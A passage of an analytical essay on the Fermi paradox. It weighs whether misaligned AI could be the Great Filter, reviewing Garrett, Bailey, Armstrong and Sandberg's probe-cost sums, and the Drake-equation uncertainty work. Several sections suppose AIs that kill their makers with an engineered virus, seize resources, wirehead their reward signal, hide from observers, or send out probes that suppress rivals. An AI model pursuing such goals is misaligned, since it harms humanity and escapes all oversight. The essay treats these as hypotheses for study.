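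*When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2019), which Sandberg cited in the 2026 dispute, draws a stranger conclusion from the same opposition. It assumes that humanity faces at most one of two perils, a misaligned AI or the Great Filter, and finds that convincing evidence for both may justify more optimism than convincing evidence for only one.

Suppose a house has two alarms, made by the same company, for two dangers that can't occur together. If one rings, the residents should get out. If both ring, at least one is faulty, and because the same company made both, the residents have reason to distrust the other too. In the same way, someone persuaded both that AI will probably destroy us and that a late filter will probably stop us has made a mistake, and perhaps tends to find arguments for doom too convincing. This applies only if both beliefs are strong, since someone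 can consistently think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying us and that the filter has a 5% chance of being late.

### Would the AI have reasons to expand?

This argument assumes that an AI that had destroyed its makers would then spread. The usual reason is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, just as Ord argued that money and computers would be. An AI could prove more theorems, make more paperclips or protect a single object for longer if it had the matter and energy of a second star.

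Competition is another reason an AI might spread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that could arrive within a few years once AI speeds up research. In such a race between AIs or governments, one that preferred to stay at home would risk losing everything else to its rivals.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give a fuller list of motives for expansion, meant to apply to almost any advanced civilisation. Some members may want to colonise space, and others may want to escape their rulers, who may send out their own probes to stop them. A civilisation that occupies only a few stars is vulnerable to a nearby supernova. Even a civilisation that wants nothing from the rest of the universe may take it to keep it from anyone hostile.

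Not all of these motives carry over to AI. A single machine in full control of its planet might have no dissidents or enthusiasts. But the safety motives would remain, since a supernova threatens a computer as much as a city.

### What it would cost to reach other galaxies

An AI's motives for spreading through space matter less if the journey takes enormous resources. Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that it would take few, even between galaxies. They assumed that future engineers will be able to copy anything found in nature, including things that reproduce themselves, and to automate any task people can do. An AI that had replaced its makers would probably already have gone a long way towards both.

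Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where other machines turn it into more solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Each cycle takes five years, but because the energy supply grows exponentially, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years and remove most of the mass in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

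The swarm then powers the launch of self-copying probes. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree, so they considered 30 grams reasonable for a self-copying machine, including its AI. Launchers such as giant electromagnetic guns accelerate the probes, so the rest of each probe is a rocket for slowing down at its destination. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they allowed 40 probes for every galaxy, compared with two at lower speeds.

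The energy needed for the version with fusion rockets takes only a few lines to work out. A moving object has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the object's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, γ is 1.67, so a 15-tonne probe needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. If the swarm turns a third of that into usable power and the launchers lose half of what they receive, launching all the probes takes about 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title.

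| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machines | Launch time, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

For readers who find a 30-gram machine implausible, the last column instead uses the weight of a self-copying spacecraft that an engineer designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. Even at that weight, the launches would take at most thousands of years, a tiny fraction of the age of a galaxy.

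Nobody has built any of this, and Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that small changes in rocket efficiency or the amount of dust between galaxies would greatly increase the energy required. With ten times as much large dust, probes would have trouble getting beyond our small group of galaxies. The plan depends less on how fast Mercury can be mined, since even if mining took a hundred times as long, it would finish in about 3,000 years.

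If the calculation is even roughly right, it makes the silence harder to explain, because N has to include civilisations in other galaxies. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. If only one in a thousand of those galaxies had produced a civilisation at our stage by then, N would be about 2,600 and, by the 3/N rule of thumb, q would be at most about 0.1%.

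Armstrong and Sandberg also thought their result weakened the case for self-destruction as an explanation for the silence. A civilisation might launch probes only a few decades after acquiring dangerous technology, so disaster would have to strike within that time in nearly every case. They took this as good news for humanity, but it is good news only if civilisations in many galaxies reached our stage. The silence across so many galaxies could equally mean that civilisations are rarer than people had supposed.

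### Machines that stay at home

The most direct objection is that an AI's goals might not require it to spread. A commenter on Lewis's original post gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI sets its own reward signal to the maximum. Such an AI might have no use for other solar systems, and we would never know it had existed.

Others have argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would choose to stay at home. *The Dark Planet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence could explore more by computing at ever smaller scales than by travelling. But two stars can power more computing than one, however efficient computing becomes, so the argument applies only to a machine that is satisfied with a limited amount.

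*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) discusses a 2026 article by Popov, who thinks that civilisations will become too complicated for their members to steer without AI, and that AI will talk them out of conquering the galaxy if their main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks AI might well give up the flags and heroic crews and still see a strong case for sending out probes.

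Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects civilisations to die out because contraception lets their populations shrink. Machines would take over more and more of the work, but Dougan argues that we don't see these machines because they never become conscious, remain tools, and stop when their owners are gone. Consciousness does not seem necessary for machines to continue, though. An acorn is presumably not conscious, yet it grows into an oak without supervision, and a probe could copy itself in the same way.

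*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation can keep up exponential growth, so the survivors expand slowly or not at all. This is a serious problem for the idea of a civilisation that doubles its energy use for ever, but less of one for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which needs 31 years of exponential growth at home and then two or three rounds of launches to reach every accessible star.

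Each of these proposals also has to apply to nearly every AI, because a single exception would fill the sky. If 1,000 AIs had replaced their makers and each had a 99% chance of staying at home, the probability that they all did would be 0.004%. For an even chance of silence, each would need a 99.93% chance of staying. Nobody has given a reason to think wireheading is that common, though it may be a common way for AI to go wrong. A law of physics that made expansion pointless would explain the silence, because it would apply to every AI.

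The weaker part of the visibility argument may be its assumption that we would notice. An AI that only wanted to protect its reward signal would have reason to place backups around other stars in case something happened to its own, but it wouldn't need many. Ivliev expects AI to expand in roughly this way, using probes, archives and small "seed" systems. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that occupying the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. We would probably miss a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and in our own galaxy a dozen planets with modest solar collectors could power probes to every star.

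Quiet expansion by many separate AIs has the same difficulty as staying at home, since one noisy AI would break the silence. Armstrong and Sandberg described a way around this. The first civilisation to expand could leave probes everywhere with orders to prevent anyone else from building their own. That one early decision would keep the whole region quiet, so the fates of later civilisations would no longer be independent and the formula (1 − q)ᴺ would not apply. AI could then be part of the explanation, though it would be an ancient AI made by another civilisation, and it would have to tolerate young civilisations. Probes sent to destroy them would take few enough resources to station at every star, so we would probably not be here.

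## Could AI end civilisations and leave no trace? Michael Garrett's proposal

An AI that destroyed its makers could still explain why we detect no other civilisations if it ended with them or never became visible. Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI brings down almost all civilisations before they can settle a second planet. Garrett is a radio astronomer who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester.

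Garrett compares how quickly AI and space settlement can develop. Progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and he thought AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Settling another planet requires coping with scarce energy, the limits of materials and a deadly environment, so a settlement that could survive without Earth might take many decades or even centuries. If technology develops in the same order elsewhere, every civilisation faces dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet.

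Garrett described two ways AI might end a civilisation. Before AI surpasses its makers, rival powers would use it in weapons and military decisions, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Later, a superintelligent AI might treat its makers as a nuisance that takes up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

Garrett thought a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer, because if one planet were lost, the others could survive and learn from it. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article about Garrett's paper, doubted that distance would help. The reader argued that machines tolerate much harder acceleration than people do, so a hostile superintelligence could reach a colony before the colonists did.

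Space technology and AI have also become harder to separate since 2024. Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, which would carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing. The company wants to launch up to a million of them. These are ambitions so far, and a data centre in orbit would not shelter people. But the Great Filter has to stop machines as well as people, and machines may be able to survive away from Earth much sooner than people can.

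### From lifetimes to numbers

Garrett tested the idea with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars. fl is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, fi is the fraction of those that develop intelligent life, and ft is the fraction of those that reach advanced technology. L is the number of years a civilisation communicates.

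Everything before L gives the rate at which new civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by L gives the number that exist at any moment. In the same way, if ten people enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, there will be about five in the shop at any moment.

Garrett put the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 per year, which he considered fairly well established. For the product of the next three he used another 0.1, an optimistic figure that astronomers often assume, although biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Multiplying the two gives one new civilisation per century, so N is about 0.01 × L. If AI ends a civilisation before it can settle other planets, L should be about 100 to 200 years, and N is 1 or 2.

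The table shows how N depends on L. The last column replaces Garrett's 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology with one in a million, a number chosen only for comparison.

| Communicating lifetime | Civilisations now, Garrett's values | Civilisations now, if life and intelligence are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 200 years | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.1 |

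If the galaxy has only one or two civilisations, radio telescopes would probably miss them, because most telescopes can look at only a tiny patch of sky at a time. Garrett therefore found that a short lifetime for civilisations is consistent with the failure of radio searches to detect any.

The radio silence is also consistent with much longer lifetimes. A Breakthrough Listen survey that Garrett cites observed 1,327 nearby stars. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be 100 among the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, and the chance that the survey included even one would be about 1 in 750,000. So the silence is no reason to prefer a lifetime of 200 years to one of 10,000. The short lifetime comes entirely from Garrett's assumption about how fast AI and space travel develop. If the last column is closer to the truth, the galaxy would probably be silent even if every civilisation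 lasted a million years.

### The civilisations that came before

The Drake equation counts only civilisations that are communicating now. That works for radio signals, which stop when the transmitters do, but an expansion through space would continue long after it began. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, ten million would have arisen in the past billion years, and probes from nearly all of them would have had time to cross the galaxy.

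By the 3/N rule of thumb, at most about one in three million of those civilisations can have started a visible expansion. If AI stopped 99.9% of them, 10,000 could still have spread. Under Garrett's optimistic values, the filter must therefore almost never fail, although the calculation of N makes a short average lifetime seem sufficient.

Garrett acknowledged that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and might spread throughout the galaxy. He took the absence of any civilisation using the energy of whole stars or galaxies as further evidence that a filter stops civilisations within a few centuries. But this reasoning is circular, because it uses the silence to show that the machines don't survive, when their failure to survive was supposed to explain the silence.

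Nuclear war is the only one of Garrett's two dangers that would clearly destroy the machines as well. An AI that killed its makers with a virus would still have a planet full of working factories, and Centauri Dreams objected that our searches should detect such machines.

### Bailey's second species

A year earlier, Bailey (2023) had suggested in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* that AI was a good candidate for the filter. Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University in the United States and wrote for intelligence analysts. Bailey argues by elimination. Natural disasters are too rare, climate change is slow enough for people to respond, and humanity has already survived decades with nuclear weapons. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that nobody fully understands, and AI is the leading example.

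The argument for ruling out nuclear weapons is weak, since one civilisation's survival for 81 years is little evidence about what they do to civilisations in general. Bailey's case for the danger of AI is stronger. Bailey uses Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, which treats advanced AI as another intelligent species on the same planet. Neanderthals disappeared when they shared the Earth with modern humans, and Bailey suspects there is room for only one most intelligent species.

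Bailey expects the two species to compete for resources, but an AI would keep acquiring them after its makers had gone. Bailey also suggested that the filter might be an ancient AI that moves through the cosmos and destroys any living rivals that reveal themselves. If so, it has not destroyed life on Earth, even though the atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for about two billion years.

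*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the general objection in response to Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who proposed that AI might not expand because it need not obey the laws of evolution. The essay considers it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers but have no interest in expanding. It concludes that either these disasters destroy the AI as well, or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far.

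### Ways to end in silence

AI can fully explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if it ends or halts nearly all of them before they send out anything that can spread. Whatever survives, including the AI, must also never expand visibly. Silent AI is AI that ends or halts a civilisation and leaves nothing visible from afar.

AI may have little time to destroy a civilisation before it spreads. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects humanity to develop self-copying machines within about a century of inventing radio, possibly before it has engines for interstellar travel. Once such probes had left, a disaster at home would come too late to stop them, because they would no longer need their home planet. Yet Ellery also notes that the probes need a capable AI to run them, so civilisations need the technology that is supposed to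 destroy them in order to spread.

A war fought with AI-enabled weapons could destroy the power stations and chip factories along with the people, leaving the AI nothing to run on. But to end a civilisation for good, the war would have to kill everyone. Survivors could rebuild within a few thousand years and face the same danger again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a 10% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of collapse followed by recovery, half of all civilisations would eventually succeed.

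An AI could also destroy itself by trying to take over too early. It might kill its makers, or ruin the biosphere they depend on, and then be unable to keep the factories running without them. Garrett thought that AI might need its makers' support but that a superintelligence would not. This kind of failure happens only between those two stages, when an AI can defeat a civilisation but can't yet replace its workers, and doesn't realise that it can't. Some AIs might well make that mistake, but it is harder to believe that nearly all would, particularly if AI improves so quickly that the dangerous period lasts only a few years.

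The remaining possibility is that the AI survives but either stays at home, perhaps because it only wants to protect its reward signal, or hides. Fear could give every AI the same reason to hide. According to the "dark forest" hypothesis, civilisations keep quiet because an older one might destroy them. Ellery points out that a frightened civilisation would still want to know what was out there, and that self-copying probes are the most efficient way to find out quietly. Another reader of Centauri Dreams thought hiding would be extremely hard, because every artefact would have to escape every kind of surveillance. But hiding from our telescopes is much easier than hiding from a civilisation a million years ahead of us.

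*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* describes an exception, in which an expanding AI could still explain the silence. If the AI could travel faster than light, it might fill the universe before anyone saw it coming and leave no observers behind. All observers would then live before the first such AI and see nothing. There is no known way to travel faster than light, and the post describes its argument as very speculative. It accepts that misaligned AI can't otherwise be the filter.

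### Ten civilisations with a shared weakness

The researcher Gavin Leech has used 27% as an illustrative probability for silent outcomes like these. If ten civilisations reached our stage and each independently had a 27% chance of ending this way, the chance that all ten did would be 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million.

That calculation treats the 27% as a known fact, like the odds on a die. But nobody knows how often AI destroys its makers and leaves no trace, and the causes may be much the same everywhere. Every civilisation might face the same technical problem in controlling AI, for example, or the same pressure to build it before a rival does. Let p be the chance of a silent end, equal for all civilisations but unknown to us. The chance that all n of them end silently is the average of pⁿ over the values that p might have, weighted by how probable we think each value is. Writing E for that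 average,

E[pⁿ] ≥ (E[p])ⁿ

The left side is larger whenever we are unsure about p and there are at least two civilisations. Raising p to a high power brings small values close to zero but hardly affects values very close to 1, so the average depends mostly on the chance that p is very high.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that p is 99%, because nearly all civilisations share some weakness, and a 75% chance that p is 3%. The average is still 27%.

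| Civilisations | Chance that AI silences all of them, if p is known to be 27% | The same chance, if p is either 99% or 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 23% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.001% |

For ten civilisations, accounting for uncertainty about p makes universal silence about 110,000 times more likely than multiplying ten 27% chances together would suggest. Anyone who rejects silent AI because of that multiplication is therefore far too confident.

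Even if AI can end civilisations without leaving a trace, the sky may be empty because there were no other civilisations. Someone who first thought that ten civilisations and none were equally likely, and that only AI could silence them, would give the ten civilisations an 18% probability after seeing the empty sky. If they knew that p, the chance that AI silences any one civilisation, was 27%, that probability would be only 2 in a million.

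Garrett's values imply ten million civilisations, and even a 99% chance of a silent end for each is far too low to make it likely that all of them were silenced. For an even chance that AI silenced them all, each could have no more than about a 1 in 14 million chance of escaping. With that many civilisations, the chance of total silence is hardly larger than the probability that AI silences civilisations almost without exception. Garrett and Bailey give reasons to expect the danger to be widespread, but these fall far short of showing that it has practically no exceptions.

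### Machines that flourish unseen

In the later paper *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) suggests almost the opposite, that civilisations may survive for ages but AI speeds up their technology so much that they soon stop producing signals we can recognise. He calls this a "transcendence filter". Something similar has begun on Earth. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful transmitters dominated our radio emissions. Since then, billions of weak digital devices have largely taken over, while most searches for aliens still look for the older kind of signal.

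The length of the detectable period, τ, depends on how fast technology grows:

τ = ln(Kmax ÷ Kmin) ÷ α

Kmin is the level of technology at which we could first detect a civilisation, Kmax is the level beyond which we no longer could, and α is the growth rate. Garrett assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so a civilisation is detectable for about 2,000 years if its technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. Garrett (2026) adds in *SETI's blind spot* that searches will tend to find slow developers, because they are detectable for longest.

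He then replaces L in the Drake equation with τ. A detectable period of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two civilisations. The calculation gives the same result whether the other civilisations have died out or are thriving undetected, so it is not evidence about what AI does to its makers.

A short detectable period could explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why we see no waste heat. Machines would give off heat whatever technology they used, which is why Garrett recommends searching for it. He expects structures that collect starlight to last for millions of years. The machines would have to use very little energy or rely on physics we don't know for us not to see their heat.

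*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) offers a reason why we might not notice them. De Visscher ran the Drake equation 100,000 times with randomly chosen values, once for living civilisations and once for AI. AI was the dominant intelligence in the galaxy in 48% of the runs, living civilisations were dominant in 16%, and neither existed in 36%. The result depends partly on a rule that AI counts as dominant wherever both exist, and partly on life being fairly common. When De Visscher made life much rarer, about 95% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

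In De Visscher's account, the AIs spread widely but are not interested in us. They keep their activities scattered and their messages narrowly directed, because a signal that reached us would waste energy. AIs that meet would merge, since each would gain the other's intelligence, so no rogue AI would be left to reveal their presence. This is one of the few answers to the problem of exceptions, though it requires every AI to agree to merge. The efficiency argument is less convincing, because a stray radio signal wastes very little energy compared with a star's uncollected light, which an AI trying to avoid waste would presumably collect.

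### Reasons to stay at home

In Popov's 2026 proposal, rational AI persuades civilisations not to conquer the galaxy. This avoids the problem of waste heat because nothing expands. The proposal doesn't require a disaster, and civilisations survive even though they stop expanding.

Ivliev objects that what is rational depends on one's goals, and expresses the case for keeping a backup near another star as a condition:

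pV > c

Here p is the chance that a catastrophe would destroy everything kept in one place, V is the value of what a distant copy would save, and c is the amount of resources needed to send it, which is very small. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as the sunlight falling on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. A civilisation launching one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years in 10,000 years.

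The condition omits the danger from the probes. A copy that changed its goals could become a rival, and a cautious AI might worry about that far more than about the energy. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection, and thought advanced civilisations might avoid building them. Ivliev replies that an AI could limit the number of copies or send probes that can't copy themselves. That would remove most of the danger and still provide a backup. Popov's explanation therefore requires nearly every AI to refuse even this precaution.

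Timing is a problem for Dougan's proposal that low birth rates end civilisations and their machines then stop working. Dougan expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to 2 billion by 2200 and not drop below 10,000 until around 3000. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from self-sustaining industry in space. If both are right, about 2 billion people will still be alive when the machines are ready to launch, and they will have several more centuries to send them.

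Dougan also infers from the absence of machines in the sky that machines never become conscious. This is circular in the same way as Garrett's reasoning, because the machines' lack of consciousness was supposed to explain their absence.

Ivliev's own explanation places the filter before self-sustaining space industry. Civilisations that develop such industry would almost certainly send out quiet probes, so probably none has ever developed it close enough for its probes to reach us. Failure to control AI may be one of the things that stop civilisations from getting that far, so a version of Garrett's idea could still be right. But the AI would have to fail along with its makers, before it could run mines and factories in space without them.

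Ivliev's explanation relies on the absence of alien probes in the Solar System, but hardly anyone has looked for them. Ellery thinks a mined asteroid would be hard to tell from a natural one, and suggests searching the Moon instead. If visiting machines had built nuclear reactors there, they might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. The machines might also have buried something for us to find once we had the technology to dig it up.

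## Is there anything to explain? Estimates that intelligent life is rare

Garrett and others who try to explain why civilisations fall silent assume that there should be many civilisations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler argued that nobody has good grounds for that assumption. They concluded that an empty galaxy, or even an otherwise empty observable universe, should not surprise us.

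"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" objects to how people use the Drake equation. Most users admit that they are unsure about several of the factors, but then multiply single best guesses for each. This treats every guess as a known fact, so the answer doesn't reflect their uncertainty.

### Nine uncertain factors

Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors. Each lies between 0 and 0.2, and we have no reason to favour any value in that range. The best guess for each factor is then 0.1, and the product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. On these figures, an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

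Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then had a computer draw each factor at random from its range many times. The galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled it up, and in half of the draws the expected number was below nine. Low values for a few factors are enough to make an empty galaxy likely. If three of the factors are 0.01 and the other six are 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.1.

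### The galaxy and the observable universe

For the real calculation, they replaced each best guess in the Drake equation with a range.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed each year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets around each of those stars | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets that develop life | practically 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
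| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilisation is detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For every factor in the Drake equation except the origin of life, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats each power of ten within the factor's range as equally likely. The average result is 27 million civilisations in our galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The paper estimates a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

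They also tried a version that relied less on their own judgement, drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published values. Those values probably lean towards optimism, since people who doubt that aliens exist write fewer papers about them. Even so, the result was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

### Why the origin of life matters so much

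Astronomers know roughly how many stars form and how many have planets. Nobody knows how easily life begins. The paper expresses the fraction of habitable planets that develop life as

fₗ = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Here V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, t is the time during which life could begin there, and λ is the rate at which life begins per unit volume. When λVt is small, fₗ is approximately λVt.

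The time could be anything from 10 million to 10 billion years, a range of three powers of ten. The volume could be that of whole oceans or of a thin film on warm rock, which adds at least twenty more powers of ten. The rate is far more uncertain, because the first molecule able to copy itself may have needed many parts to come together in the right order by chance. For comparison, a medium-sized protein that had to find its working shape by trying shapes at random would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured the ones that do. There was no evolution to help before life began, though chemistry may have provided a short cut that nobody has found.

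Sandberg, Drexler and Ord represented this ignorance with a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. On this curve, there is about a 50% chance that life begins on most habitable planets and a 33% chance that it begins on fewer than one in 10²², about the number of stars in the observable universe. The second possibility contributes most of the 38% chance that we are alone. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone was still 32%.

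### Fodor's objection

James Fodor, who also criticised Ord's risk estimates, thinks the answer comes from the width of that curve. In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, he points out that the origin of life is the only factor the original paper treats this way, and he finds no clear reason for choosing 50 powers of ten. He rebuilt the model and gave the origin of life a range taken from published estimates, as the original paper had done for intelligence. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose only from 47% to 50%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 0.004%.

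Keeping the curve centred on one origin per planet and changing only its width has a similar effect.

| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Chance that life begins on fewer than 1 in 10²² habitable planets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 33% |

Sandberg defended the wide range in 2018, two years before Fodor's critique, in a set of questions and answers also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The range describes what we don't know, so anyone who wants a narrower one has to show how they know that life doesn't begin far less often than their range allows. Fodor prefers a range of 1% to 100%, citing a calculation by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis based on how soon life appeared on Earth. But Lineweaver and Davis began by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That assumption almost ruled out rare life before they looked at any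 evidence, because it gave all values below 0.1% a combined chance of only one in a thousand.

Sandberg has the better argument on this point, because the puzzle exists only for people who are confident that life is common. But that doesn't establish the 38% figure. Someone who thinks a standard deviation of 10 is wide enough should still be very surprised if we are alone in the observable universe.

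Fodor also checked six of the lowest published estimates and found that the paper had misreported four of them. This weakens the calculation based on the literature, particularly its 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The main calculation doesn't use those estimates for the origin of life.

Fodor's preferred values give a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that we are alone in the observable universe. It would therefore be mildly surprising if the galaxy were empty, and a serious puzzle if the whole universe were, provided that civilisations can cross between galaxies as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated.

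### How silence changes the estimates

None of these figures takes account of the silence itself. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* adds it in several forms, each considered separately.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of planets with life | Median lifetime of a civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
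| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 years |
| No civilisation using a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

The result for starlight assumes a 50% chance that using a whole galaxy's light is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilisation manages it.

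The silence lowers the estimated number of civilisations, so the estimate of at least one factor must also fall, and the factor with the widest range of plausible values falls most. Life could be a billion times rarer than we thought without contradicting anything biologists know, whereas estimates of how long civilisations last span only eight powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore concluded that the silence is very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

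The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because the median lifetime could not have changed. The formula for settlement uses the rate at which civilisations appear, not how long they last. In the model, a late filter that stops almost every civilisation before it spreads could only be represented by the fraction that become detectable, and that fraction never falls below 1%. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion could change if this fraction were extremely uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten.

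A simpler calculation allows for a late filter from the start. Let E be the probability, before looking at the sky, of an early filter strong enough to keep it empty. Let F be the same for a late filter, and assume that we don't have both. Silence rules out the cases with no filter, so

probability of a late filter after seeing the silence = F ÷ (E + F)

Suppose F is 1%. Someone who takes E to be 38%, the paper's probability that we are alone in the observable universe, should raise the probability of a late filter to 2.6%. Someone almost sure that life and intelligence are common, with E at 1%, should raise it to 50%. The silence is equally strong evidence for both kinds of filter, so it raises the probability of a late filter only slightly when an early one was already likely.

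An early filter also doesn't make us safe, as Sandberg notes. We would still have to judge nuclear war or AI by other evidence.

### Carter's coincidence and Hanson's locks

An early filter could lie in the origin of life or in later improbable steps between the first cells and humans. Earth's history may hold evidence about how hard these steps were.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is roughly equal to the time the Sun will keep the planet habitable. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for the two periods to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star allows, nearly every planet becomes uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. It will evolve on only a few planets, mostly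 late, and all observers will live on those few. Carter thought this second possibility best explained the match.

The view that intelligent life rarely evolves requires at least one hard step, an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Hanson used combination locks to show what a series of hard steps would look like in hindsight. In his example, you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock usually takes ten times as long as the one before. You will almost always fail. The last column of the table shows what happens in the rare hours when you succeed.

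| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average, another 14 minutes are left over at the end. The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, yet in the successful hours they take the same time. A lock that usually needs 100 hours is about equally likely to open in any minute of a particular hour, and so is one that usually needs ten. In the successful hours, the openings of the hard locks are therefore scattered at random. With n hard steps in a period of length T, the average gap, including the time left at the end, is

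T ÷ (n + 1)

The difficulty of the steps affects only how often anyone succeeds. If the usual waiting times are β₁, β₂ and so on up to βₙ, then

chance of completing all n steps ≈ Tⁿ ÷ (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

For the two hardest locks alone, this gives 1 ÷ (2 × 10 × 100), or one in 2,000.

Earth's oceans formed about 4.2 billion years ago, and the planet may support complex life for about another billion years. If that remaining billion years is typical of the gaps between hard steps, there have been about four hard steps. Carter had assumed that about five billion years remained, so he expected only one or two. After climate scientists shortened their estimate of the time remaining, he revised his own estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

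Hanson found five periods between major changes in the fossil record, lasting about 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years. The periods aren't very equal, but random gaps wouldn't be either, so this test is easy to pass. Models of how fast civilisations spread through space rely on the same mathematics.

### Do Earth's dates show that the steps were hard?

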